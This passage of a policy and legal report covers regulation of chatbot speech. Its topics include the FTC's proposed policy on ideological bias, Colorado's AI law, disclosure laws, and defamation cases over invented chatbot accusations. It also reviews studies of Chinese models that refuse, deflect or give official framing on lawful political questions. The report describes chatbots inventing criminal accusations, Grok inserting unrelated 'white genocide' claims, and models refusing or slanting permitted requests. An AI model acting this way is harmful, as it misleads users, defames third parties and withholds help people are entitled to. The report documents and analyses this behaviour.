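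Chatbots differ from newspapers in ways that support the FTC's case. Every reader of a newspaper sees the same edition, so rivals and critics can expose its bias. A chatbot answers each user privately, and the instructions behind the answer may be secret. ICLE relies on competition to correct the problem, citing how quickly Google revised Gemini after the public saw its ideologically distorted pictures. But those distortions were obvious, and a slight tilt in millions of private answers would be much harder to notice. This is a good reason to make companies reveal more about their models, but it does not make the FTC a better judge of historical accuracy.

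### Who decides what is accurate

Who judges accuracy matters because governments themselves take disputed or false positions. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now describes the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim". A chatbot that followed the WHO would contradict the CDC. The FTC has not threatened anyone over such an answer, but Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF use the example to ask who would decide which answer was distorted. They add that a future commission could apply the same policy to climate science.

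The FTC concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", but its examples come from one side of American politics. It mentions "historical injustices" and warns of companies that would suppress accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'".

Grok would make a better test of the FTC's neutrality. In May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users could not have expected this from a "truth-seeking" companion. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF complain that the FTC never acted against xAI, while the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". The FTC had not yet published its theory in 2025, so its inaction is weak evidence of how it would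 apply the policy now, though the law against deception already existed.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier taken a narrower view of the law. He dissented when the commission referred a complaint about Snap, the company behind Snapchat, to the Justice Department, arguing that the use of Section 5 was wrong and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but around the same time several states alleged that Snap had advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers even though the chatbot gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from parents. If the federal complaint was similar, Moriarty finds the dissent hard to reconcile with the new proposal, because Snap had made an explicit claim about its product.

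The proposal also drew opposition from outside the left. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, warns the agency against becoming the "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern about state laws but urges it to use Section 5 with restraint.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go furthest and call the proposed policy a prior restraint. They rely on *Bantam Books*, the case about the Rhode Island commission's letters. The comparison is imperfect because the commission named particular books and a policeman followed up on its letters, whereas the FTC has named no chatbot that must change. A provider can release a model without asking the FTC, and any penalty would come afterwards. The policy would look more like a prior restraint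 if FTC staff began sending providers lists of unacceptable answers. For now, the likelier harm is a chilling effect, since an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

### When state law gives way

Federal law can override, or preempt, a state law that conflicts with it. Courts usually find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws at once or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC correctly argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with the federal ban on deception, but it has not shown that any state has such a law.

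If a state requires hiring software to avoid screening out older applicants, a developer can adjust the software, tell employers what it changed, and comply with both the state law and the FTC Act. The developer would deceive employers only if it hid the adjustment, which no state requires it to do. ICLE knows of no state AI law, good or bad, that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

The FTC therefore has to argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of the Act. In the one case it cites, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on securities issued by gas pipeline companies because Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over the pipelines' finances. Congress has given the FTC no comparable control over AI, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside Section 5 for decades. TechFreedom's *Letter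 re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) reminded the agency, before it published its proposal, that the text of Section 5 preempts no state law. Ferguson himself, when he was Virginia's solicitor general, called preemption based on obstructing Congress's purposes "an incoherent doctrine".

An agency also cannot give itself new powers by issuing a policy statement. The Federal Communications Commission tried something similar when it published internet freedom principles in 2005 and then relied on them in an order against Comcast, a cable company that was interfering with file-sharing traffic. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the agency had not based it on any duty that Congress had assigned.

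The FTC's narrower point is that a company that deceives its customers cannot defend itself by saying it was trying to obey a state law. That point is sound, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF do not dispute it. Some companies might also welcome the broader theory as a way to fight state regulation. Purnell and Thierer, who count more than 1,800 pending AI bills, mostly in the states, also want relief from the patchwork of state rules, but they think Congress should provide it.

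### Colorado and Grok

The Colorado law that Trump's order criticized was Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024. It applied mainly to "high-risk" systems, which made or substantially influenced important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintended but unlawful effects on a group. Developers also had to document known risks, and businesses had to assess their systems regularly and tell people when a system had contributed to a decision against them.

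In April 2026 xAI sued, claiming that the law would force Grok to adopt the state's views. The Justice Department then intervened on xAI's side.

The claim was hard to apply to most of what Grok does. The law did not treat a chatbot that answered questions as high-risk if its provider had a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content and nobody used it for one of the listed decisions. Grok would have come under the strict rules if a landlord used it to screen tenants, but not if a student asked it about the history of racism.

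But the condition for that exemption partly supported xAI's case. To avoid the strict rules, a provider needed a policy against content that the legislature considered harmful, and "harmful" is at least as vague as "offensive" in the Licensing Act. The law also exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Critics could fairly object that the state penalised some unintended differences between groups while permitting some deliberate ones. Even so, Moriarty is right that the law did not expressly require anyone to "embed ideological bias" in a model, despite the allegation in Trump's order.

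Enforcement paused, and Colorado's legislature replaced the law before a court could settle these questions. The revised version, Senate Bill 26-189, will apply from January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems used to materially influence the same kinds of important decisions and excludes systems not intended for them. Developers must supply specified documentation, and businesses must notify the people affected. Existing civil rights law determines what counts as discrimination.

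The FTC published its proposal after this revision, and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the rules in dispute were already gone. The FTC answers that the revised law raises similar concerns, because a developer might still be liable for discrimination by its customers and might alter its model's output to protect itself. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that the revised law limits a developer's liability to uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. On that reading, xAI would face little risk of liability if a landlord decided on his own to screen tenants with Grok, and its complaint that the state dictates Grok's opinions would be much harder to make against the new law than the old one.

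The federal government's objection is easier to understand for predictive software than for a chatbot. If a lender's model predicts who will repay a loan, changing it to narrow a gap between groups may make its predictions slightly less accurate. A state may decide that fair lending is worth the lost accuracy, and the federal government may disagree. But the lender is not deceived if the developer discloses the change, and Colorado's documentation requirement makes the change harder to hide.

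In its announcement, the FTC says Colorado appears to "coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to advance the state's ideological objectives. Purnell and Thierer agree, but they say the FTC is repeating the state's mistake. In either case, a company would be altering its model to satisfy a government, whether it feared liability for discrimination in Colorado or an FTC investigation for pursuing "equity". A provider subject to both might decide that the safest chatbot is one that says as little as possible about discrimination or equity.

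In a footnote to the proposal, the FTC argues that a state law restricting truthful speech because somebody else might use that speech to discriminate would violate the First Amendment. It sets the question aside as "orthogonal" to its own reading of the FTC Act.

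## Required disclosures, liability for false answers and a proposed duty of truth

The FTC's proposal would let a provider keep a slant in its chatbot if the provider told users about it. Several legislatures already require simpler notices. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that fails to do so.

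California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for actual losses if they are greater. In Utah, a business that uses a chatbot to deal with consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious.

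Another California law, Assembly Bill 489, took effect in January 2026 and bars companies from using words or titles that imply that a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed health professional. A chatbot may still explain what a rash might be, but it may not call itself a dermatologist. The California law mostly restricts how a company presents its service, but Illinois restricted the service itself in August 2025, when it prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it.

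Officials can enforce most of these rules from a transcript without ruling on any disputed question. Role-play cases are harder because, if a user asks a companion chatbot to play a surgeon in a story, a court might have to decide whether the character's lines imply a real licence.

### When a state may compel a fact

All these notices are compelled speech, and American courts judge some kinds of compelled speech more leniently than others. The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline.

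Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The justices reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding such facts. For most other compelled speech, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

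The Court limited the lenient *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a 5–4 decision about California pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. California required licensed clinics to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the test because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic.

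California required unlicensed pregnancy centres to disclose only a true fact about themselves, that they were unlicensed, but they also won their challenge. The state had not shown that the public was confused, and a centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

A law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human should survive First Amendment review, because the notice is short, undisputed and about the provider's own product. New York's version is slightly more open to challenge than California's, since it applies even where no user is confused.

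A notice about "ideology" fits the test badly because the dispute is usually about whether the company has put ideology ahead of accuracy. Two federal appeals courts have rejected comparable requirements. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule requiring companies to report that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free", or free of minerals that fund armed groups around the Congo. The judges thought the phrase made a company confess moral responsibility for a war. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social network X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. It held that the law forced platforms to give opinions on contested subjects.

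A rule requiring a provider to publish its system prompt would be easier to defend. The provider might object that the rule exposed its trade secrets, but it could not object that the government had written the prompt.

### Who is at fault for an invented statement

A notice may make the user more cautious, but it does little for a third person whom the chatbot accuses of a crime. That person's remedy is defamation law. In the United States, he must normally prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about him to somebody else and was at fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

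An invented accusation is plainly false, but fault is hard to prove because no employee wrote it or read it before the user did. Section 230, the federal "safe harbor" that Missouri's attorney general warned companies they might lose, may also protect providers. Volokh and Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not cover text the company's own model generates.

OpenAI won the first major ruling on liability for false answers. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. The lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement, and Riehl found within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. He did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

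In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) quotes at length:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He knew that ChatGPT invented things, and he had seen repeated warnings.
2. Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading".
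3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would make a provider liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took". Her answer follows from the negligence standard, but it requires an injured person to identify a specific precaution the company should have taken in a system he cannot examine.

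Goldman's blog calls the lawsuit terrible and says it reveals little about stronger ones. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case on damages. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts after Google search results falsely stated that the company had settled a deceptive-sales case with the state attorney general.

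### Starbuck and the value of notice

Robby Starbuck, the activist whose complaints Senator Blackburn raised with Google, sued the company in Delaware in October 2025. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that he had already settled a similar suit against Meta. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's models made about him between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include false claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

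Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. His best argument is that he had warned Google, whereas nobody had given OpenAI such warnings about Walters. In December 2023 he complained publicly to Google's chief executive about false answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had failed to help and had resigned. His written notices reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the people responsible read the notices, could have acted and did nothing, they may have known that the model was still producing falsehoods.

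On July 24, 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, so the case can proceed to discovery, in which the parties must hand over evidence to each other. The ruling does not indicate who will win, because at this stage a Delaware plaintiff need only show that his claim is possible. Under that standard, Judge Meghan Adams accepted even the chatbot's own "admissions" that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had designed it to damage its political opponents.

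Those admissions are poor evidence. A model's account of its own design is generated text like any other, and users can often prompt a model to produce the admission they want. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, called them "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The notices and Google's internal records should matter much more.

Google also relied on its warnings that answers may be inaccurate. Judge Adams declined to consider them yet because she had no evidence of which warnings Google had shown to whom. She added that Delaware law does not require a recipient to have believed the statement, so part of the reasoning that helped OpenAI in Georgia does not apply.

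If a general warning were always a defence, no one could sue a chatbot company for defamation, as Goldman's blog points out. That would be a strange result, since a newspaper could not print accusations of rape under a banner saying that some of its articles were invented. Providers' marketing also undercuts their warnings. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, compare the marketing for several chatbots with their disclaimers. Microsoft promised that Bing would help users "Get an actual answer", then advised them to double-check the facts. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects such warnings to lose force as people come to trust chatbots more.

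She also doubts that Walters would have won in England, where a claimant must show that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. A statement seen by one reader who didn't believe it would be unlikely to meet that test.

### What European law requires

European law has no general rule that a chatbot must be accurate, but several laws cover particular kinds of false or illegal answer. The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. Article 6 protects a hosting company from liability for illegal content that it doesn't know about, or that it removes quickly once it does. But the protection applies only to information "provided by a recipient of the service", and it is not clear that a chatbot's answer qualifies.

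A Munich court has decided a case about a false answer in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme. The overview answered yes and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies and made connections that appeared in none of the web pages it cited. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still produced much the same answer.

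In its judgment of May 28 (LG München I, 2026), the court prohibited Google from repeating eight of the ten statements the publisher had complained about. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. The judges treated the overview as Google's own content, so the protections for hosts and search engines did not apply. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026), they reasoned that a victim would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the false claim existed only in the overview.

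Google's label and links to sources did not help its case. German courts assume that many people read only the front page of a newspaper, and the Munich judges thought casual users would treat the overview the same way. The Georgia judge had asked what one well-informed journalist would believe. If most chatbot users are more like the casual searcher than the journalist, the Munich approach is more realistic.

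The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal. SKW Schwarz, a law firm, compares it with another German decision that took a different approach, so the law is not settled even in Germany. The publisher did not have to prove that Google was at fault, because a German injunction of this kind stops a statement without punishing anyone for it. But an American court would be wary of the remedy, because an order against future statements, made before a full trial, is a prior restraint in American terms. The order is far narrower than the one in *Near v. Minnesota*, which shut down a whole newspaper, because Google may still say anything else about the publisher.

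The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers statements about living people. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and obliges companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors about them corrected, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint under these provisions on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Errors are hard to correct because a language model does not store a file on each person that an engineer can edit, so the provider may have to filter the answers or retrain the model.

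The AI Act requires accuracy only of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not harm to reputation. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so companies will probably dispute whether a dangerously wrong medical answer is a defect in the software or just bad information.

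### Careless speech

None of these rules covers an answer that is slightly wrong about a subject rather than a person. For example, a chatbot that summarises the philosophy of mind using only Western thinkers doesn't defame or injure anyone. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute want providers to have a legal duty to reduce such errors and omissions, which they call "careless speech".

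An answer counts as careless speech if it meets two conditions. The user must have asked for something that requires factual information, and an average user would reasonably take the answer as truthful. The answer must also have at least one of seven faults:

- It contains false or invented statements.
- It relies mainly on one viewpoint where others are well established.
- It omits context that readers need.
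- It gives no sign of uncertainty where there is reason for doubt.
- It cites no sources, although the user asked for facts.
- Its references do not come from the texts they point to.
- It summarises a source inaccurately.

Their examples date from 2023 and early 2024. When asked why Boris Johnson had been indicted, Bing explained the charges and linked to a *Financial Times* article. Johnson had never been indicted, and the article discussed his troubles alongside Donald Trump's. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but in January 2026 the Munich overview also cited a page that did not support its claims.

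The three researchers worry less about such blunders than about subtle mistakes that only an expert would notice. Each does little harm, but together they may narrow what people know. A model favours whatever its training text repeats most often, so minority accounts of history can disappear. Websites then publish the model's answers, and later models learn from them. A model trained to avoid offensive content can have a similar effect if it refuses to discuss a genocide.

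Wachter and colleagues looked for an existing duty of truth in EU law and found only limited duties. Advertisers must not mislead consumers. Some countries require the press to be accurate, and many require public archives to keep accurate records. A non-binding UNESCO recommendation calls on researchers to search honestly for knowledge. Most of these duties fall on public bodies or particular professions. Freedom of expression protects incorrect statements, and the European Court of Human Rights has declined to settle questions of historical fact.

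The researchers argue that a provider could take on the duties of the people its product replaces. A chatbot that decides which patients need urgent care does part of a clinician's job, so there is a reason to hold its provider to clinical standards. This is harder to argue for general chatbots. For those, the researchers find the most promising model in a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, the phrases a search engine offers while somebody types. They propose extending this kind of responsibility from defamation to careless speech.

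### A duty of truth without an official truth

Under the proposal, providers of general-purpose models, and of commercial products built on them, would have to minimise careless speech, align their models with reliable sources and make a plurality of sources a design goal. A provider might train its model to express doubt, for example, or have experts correct it during post-training. The researchers want these choices to be made through open, democratic processes.

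The proposed duty is meant to avoid creating an official truth by regulating how a model presents its claims. Its definition does not depend on any one theory of truth, and several of the seven faults concern sourcing, balance and uncertainty. A regulator could check whether a cited article supports a sentence without deciding whether the article is right. That part of the proposal is persuasive, and it would have caught both the Johnson answer and the Munich overview.

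The other faults are harder to judge, because somebody has to decide which viewpoints are well established and which missing context is vital. The CDC now contradicts the World Health Organization on vaccines and autism, so a demand for plurality could oblige a chatbot to present a discredited theory as one side of a debate. The researchers accept that observers "can justifiably disagree" about whether an answer is careless speech. That concession is reasonable in an academic article, but a company facing a fine would be entitled to a clearer rule.

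The researchers also describe careless speech as inevitable in current models. A strict duty would therefore put every provider in breach of the law from its first day, the result the Georgia judge refused to accept. A duty to "minimise" careless speech avoids this only if a court or regulator decides how much effort is enough.

Free-speech law would be a serious obstacle in the United States. It may be a smaller one in Europe, where, according to Security Management, the Munich court held that statements an algorithm produces lack the protection that people's opinions enjoy. But readers also have an interest in receiving information, and a rule that made chatbots avoid uncertain subjects would harm readers whether or not chatbots have rights.

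No legislature appears to have adopted the proposal. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its draft AI Liability Directive, one of the laws the researchers had examined as a possible route. Governments have been more willing to demand truth without the proposal's safeguards. China's Article 4 requires providers to make answers more accurate, and Trump's procurement order requires models to be truthful, but neither requires a plurality of sources chosen through an open process.

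### Who decides, and who pays for mistakes

| | Who decides | When | Procedure | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence under the 1662 Act | The archbishop's chaplain or another licenser | Before printing | Private reading, with no deadline or appeal | Authors, printers and readers, if the licenser refuses a harmless book |
| Notice that a chatbot is not human | The legislature, for all covered chatbots | Before the conversation or during it | A lawsuit if the notice is missing | Providers, if the notice is needless, though it costs little |
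| American defamation law | A judge and often a jury | After somebody has seen the statement | Evidence from both sides, then appeal | The person defamed, unless he can prove fault |
| German injunction | Judges | After the statement appears, and for later answers | A hearing, then appeal | The provider, even if it was not at fault |
| Proposed duty of truth | Undecided | During development and use | Open, democratic processes, not yet specified | The provider, and users if it becomes too cautious |

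Under licensing, officials could block a harmless book without facing any consequences. American defamation law protects publishers from similar mistakes, but it leaves many injured people without compensation as a result. The plaintiff generally has to prove that the statement was false, at least where it concerns a public matter, whereas truth was not a defense to a charge of seditious libel.

Licensing also depended on printers bringing their work to the licensers, just as lawsuits depend on people who can afford to sue. Starbuck had lawyers and a large following but still needed more than two and a half years from his first complaint to get past Google's motion to dismiss.

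Enforcing a duty of truth would require a way to find errors. If a regulator tested models before release, it would need a bank of questions and a view of what counts as a good answer, much as Chinese officials have now. If courts acted only on complaints, they would mostly hear about obvious mistakes, because users would not notice the subtle ones.

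## What approval rules do to a model's answers

The Chinese regulator publishes the names of the chatbots that pass its filing tests, but not their answers. Researchers have therefore asked Chinese models and models from other countries the same questions. Most studies find that the Chinese models withhold or slant more information about politics. It is much harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the approval rules.

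### Refusal, omission and official framing

A chatbot asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, might reply that it cannot discuss him, which is a refusal. It might describe his literary criticism and leave out his imprisonment, which is an omission. Or it might describe him as a criminal whom a court punished according to law. This is official framing, which presents the government's version of a disputed subject as fact.

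When a model refuses to answer, the user at least learns that the subject is sensitive and can look elsewhere. Answers that omit facts or adopt the official framing give no such warning. They are also harder for researchers to count, because a computer can search thousands of replies for "I'm sorry", but noticing what a fluent biography leaves out takes someone who knows the subject.

### The 145 questions

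Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a study that later researchers have built on. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The questions were bland, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". Their topics came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Most models answered each question in 100 separate conversations.

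The results for questions in Chinese were:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% |
| American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. One Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo as "a Japanese scientist" known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another model's answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and stated that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

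The gap in refusals is very large, but the gap in accuracy is less consistent, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about as accurate as the GPT models. Answer length is even weaker evidence because, although the Chinese models' answers were shorter on average even without the refusals, much of that difference comes from GPT-4o. In Pan and Xu's supplement, ChatGLM's remaining answers averaged 447 characters and DeepSeek's about 400, compared with just under 390 for GPT-4 and nearly 1,000 for GPT-4o.

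Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI graders more than 90% of the time. But their list included "I do not know", so a model with no information about a village protest could count as refusing to discuss it. They also queried the models through programming interfaces, so they did not measure what ordinary users see in an app. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, it responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject and erasing the conversation.

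Pan and Xu questioned seven of the nine models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025. The 2023 versions predate the February 2024 document that limited how often a Chinese chatbot may refuse permitted questions. BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a Chinese chatbot released today would refuse.

To find out whether the Chinese models were less capable or more likely to refuse questions in general, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, China's charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On these, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was considerably smaller. They also compared each model's replies in Chinese and English, except for Ernie Bot, which they questioned only in Chinese. Models tended to refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one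 between Chinese and American models.

### Chinese cities, foreign cities and invented ones

A Chinese model might often refuse political questions because its developer made it cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this explanation with newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026). Their main comparison was between four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

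The researchers matched 58 requests for help with political abuses, such as rigging an election or planning a coup, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' refusal rate minus the American models' rate was 18.4 percentage points higher for the political requests than for the non-political ones, which suggests that the Chinese models were especially cautious about politics.

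Eight models are too few to establish this. The researchers calculated the difference for all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. About 17 divisions gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so the probability of getting such a result from arbitrary labels was 0.243. Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05, which would require the real division to rank among the top three. When Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points. Asking more questions would not solve the problem, because the comparison is between developers and the study included only a few.

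The requests were also an odd test of Chinese rules. Article 4 forbids content that threatens China's political system, but it does not obviously forbid a plan to rig an election in an unnamed country. Developers everywhere have reasons to refuse such a request.

The researchers' other experiment was much more informative because it compared each model with itself. They wrote 72 requests from an imaginary citizen who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. For example, a request about a new minimum-wage policy named Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in the third.

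In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in real foreign countries and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. General caution cannot explain the difference, since the request was otherwise the same.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people (59.7%) than when it involved only research or writing (32.6%). They refused 53.7% of requests to help organise support for the government. Political scientists had already found a similar pattern in censorship of Chinese social media, where posts that might bring people together were more likely to be removed than posts that criticised officials. But the models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests to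 write something critical that involved no organising.

In Chinese, the models refused outright less often than in English but deflected more often. They sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting only outright refusals would therefore overstate how helpful Chinese models were in Chinese.

Two AI systems classified the answers in these experiments. Human coders checked a sample of 480 and largely agreed, though a full human check was still under way when the study appeared.

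### Fluent answers that a refusal count misses

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study from March 2026, asked four small open-weight models about eight sensitive subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and Xinjiang. The prompts were in Chinese and deliberately accusatory or provocative. Human readers sorted the answers, and an answer could fall into more than one category:

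| Model | Developer | Refused | Official framing | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 12% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 19% |

Qwen's answers repeated the government's position, and DeepSeek's did the same with more errors. GLM either gave the facts or refused to answer, while Phi mostly avoided the point. Counting only refusals would have made GLM look like the most censored of the four and Qwen look completely open, which is nearly the reverse of the true order.

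Each model's 32 answers came from only 16 prompts, so these percentages are rough. Two readers agreed perfectly about refusals and fairly well about official framing, but much less about evasion. Frank's larger survey shows how misleading a small set of questions can be. He compared how often models censored questions about China and matched questions about Western countries. With eight questions of each kind, the Chinese model Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than Western ones. With 32 questions, the difference was 9 points. Baidu's ERNIE changed from censoring Western subjects 50 points more often to censoring Chinese subjects 74 points more often. Most of the 38 models with usable results showed little difference. Four showed large differences, including one American model, Amazon's Nova.

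Researchers at three American universities found a similar pattern in models that describe pictures (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*). They tested seven Chinese models and two others with photographs and written questions, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. One answer described a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center". A search for refusal phrases found 73% of the outright refusals but only 4.6% of the answers with official framing.

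Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers with official framing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose to 4.6%. Frank also found more official framing in newer Qwen models, although he based his refusal figures on 16 prompts per model and used an AI system to score the framing. When he checked the system on a separate set of answers, a human reader agreed with only 14 of its 43 "evasive" labels.

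Yang and colleagues had two AI judges read every answer and three human experts read 200. The experts often disagreed about official framing, which requires much more interpretation to identify than refusal does. Both AI judges missed more than half of the cases of official framing that a majority of the experts found, so the real rates may be higher than reported. One judge found official framing 3.2 times as often in Chinese models as in other models, while the second judge and the human experts found it 1.6 times as often. With only nine models, the difference between Chinese and other models was not statistically significant.

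China's filing tests, which limit both refusals and unacceptable answers, would encourage this shift. But the timing does not clearly support this explanation, because the first of the four Qwen models appeared in August 2024, six months after the document that already contained these limits. The later models were also more capable and mostly slightly larger, and the newest had a different design, so changes in the rules are only one possible explanation.

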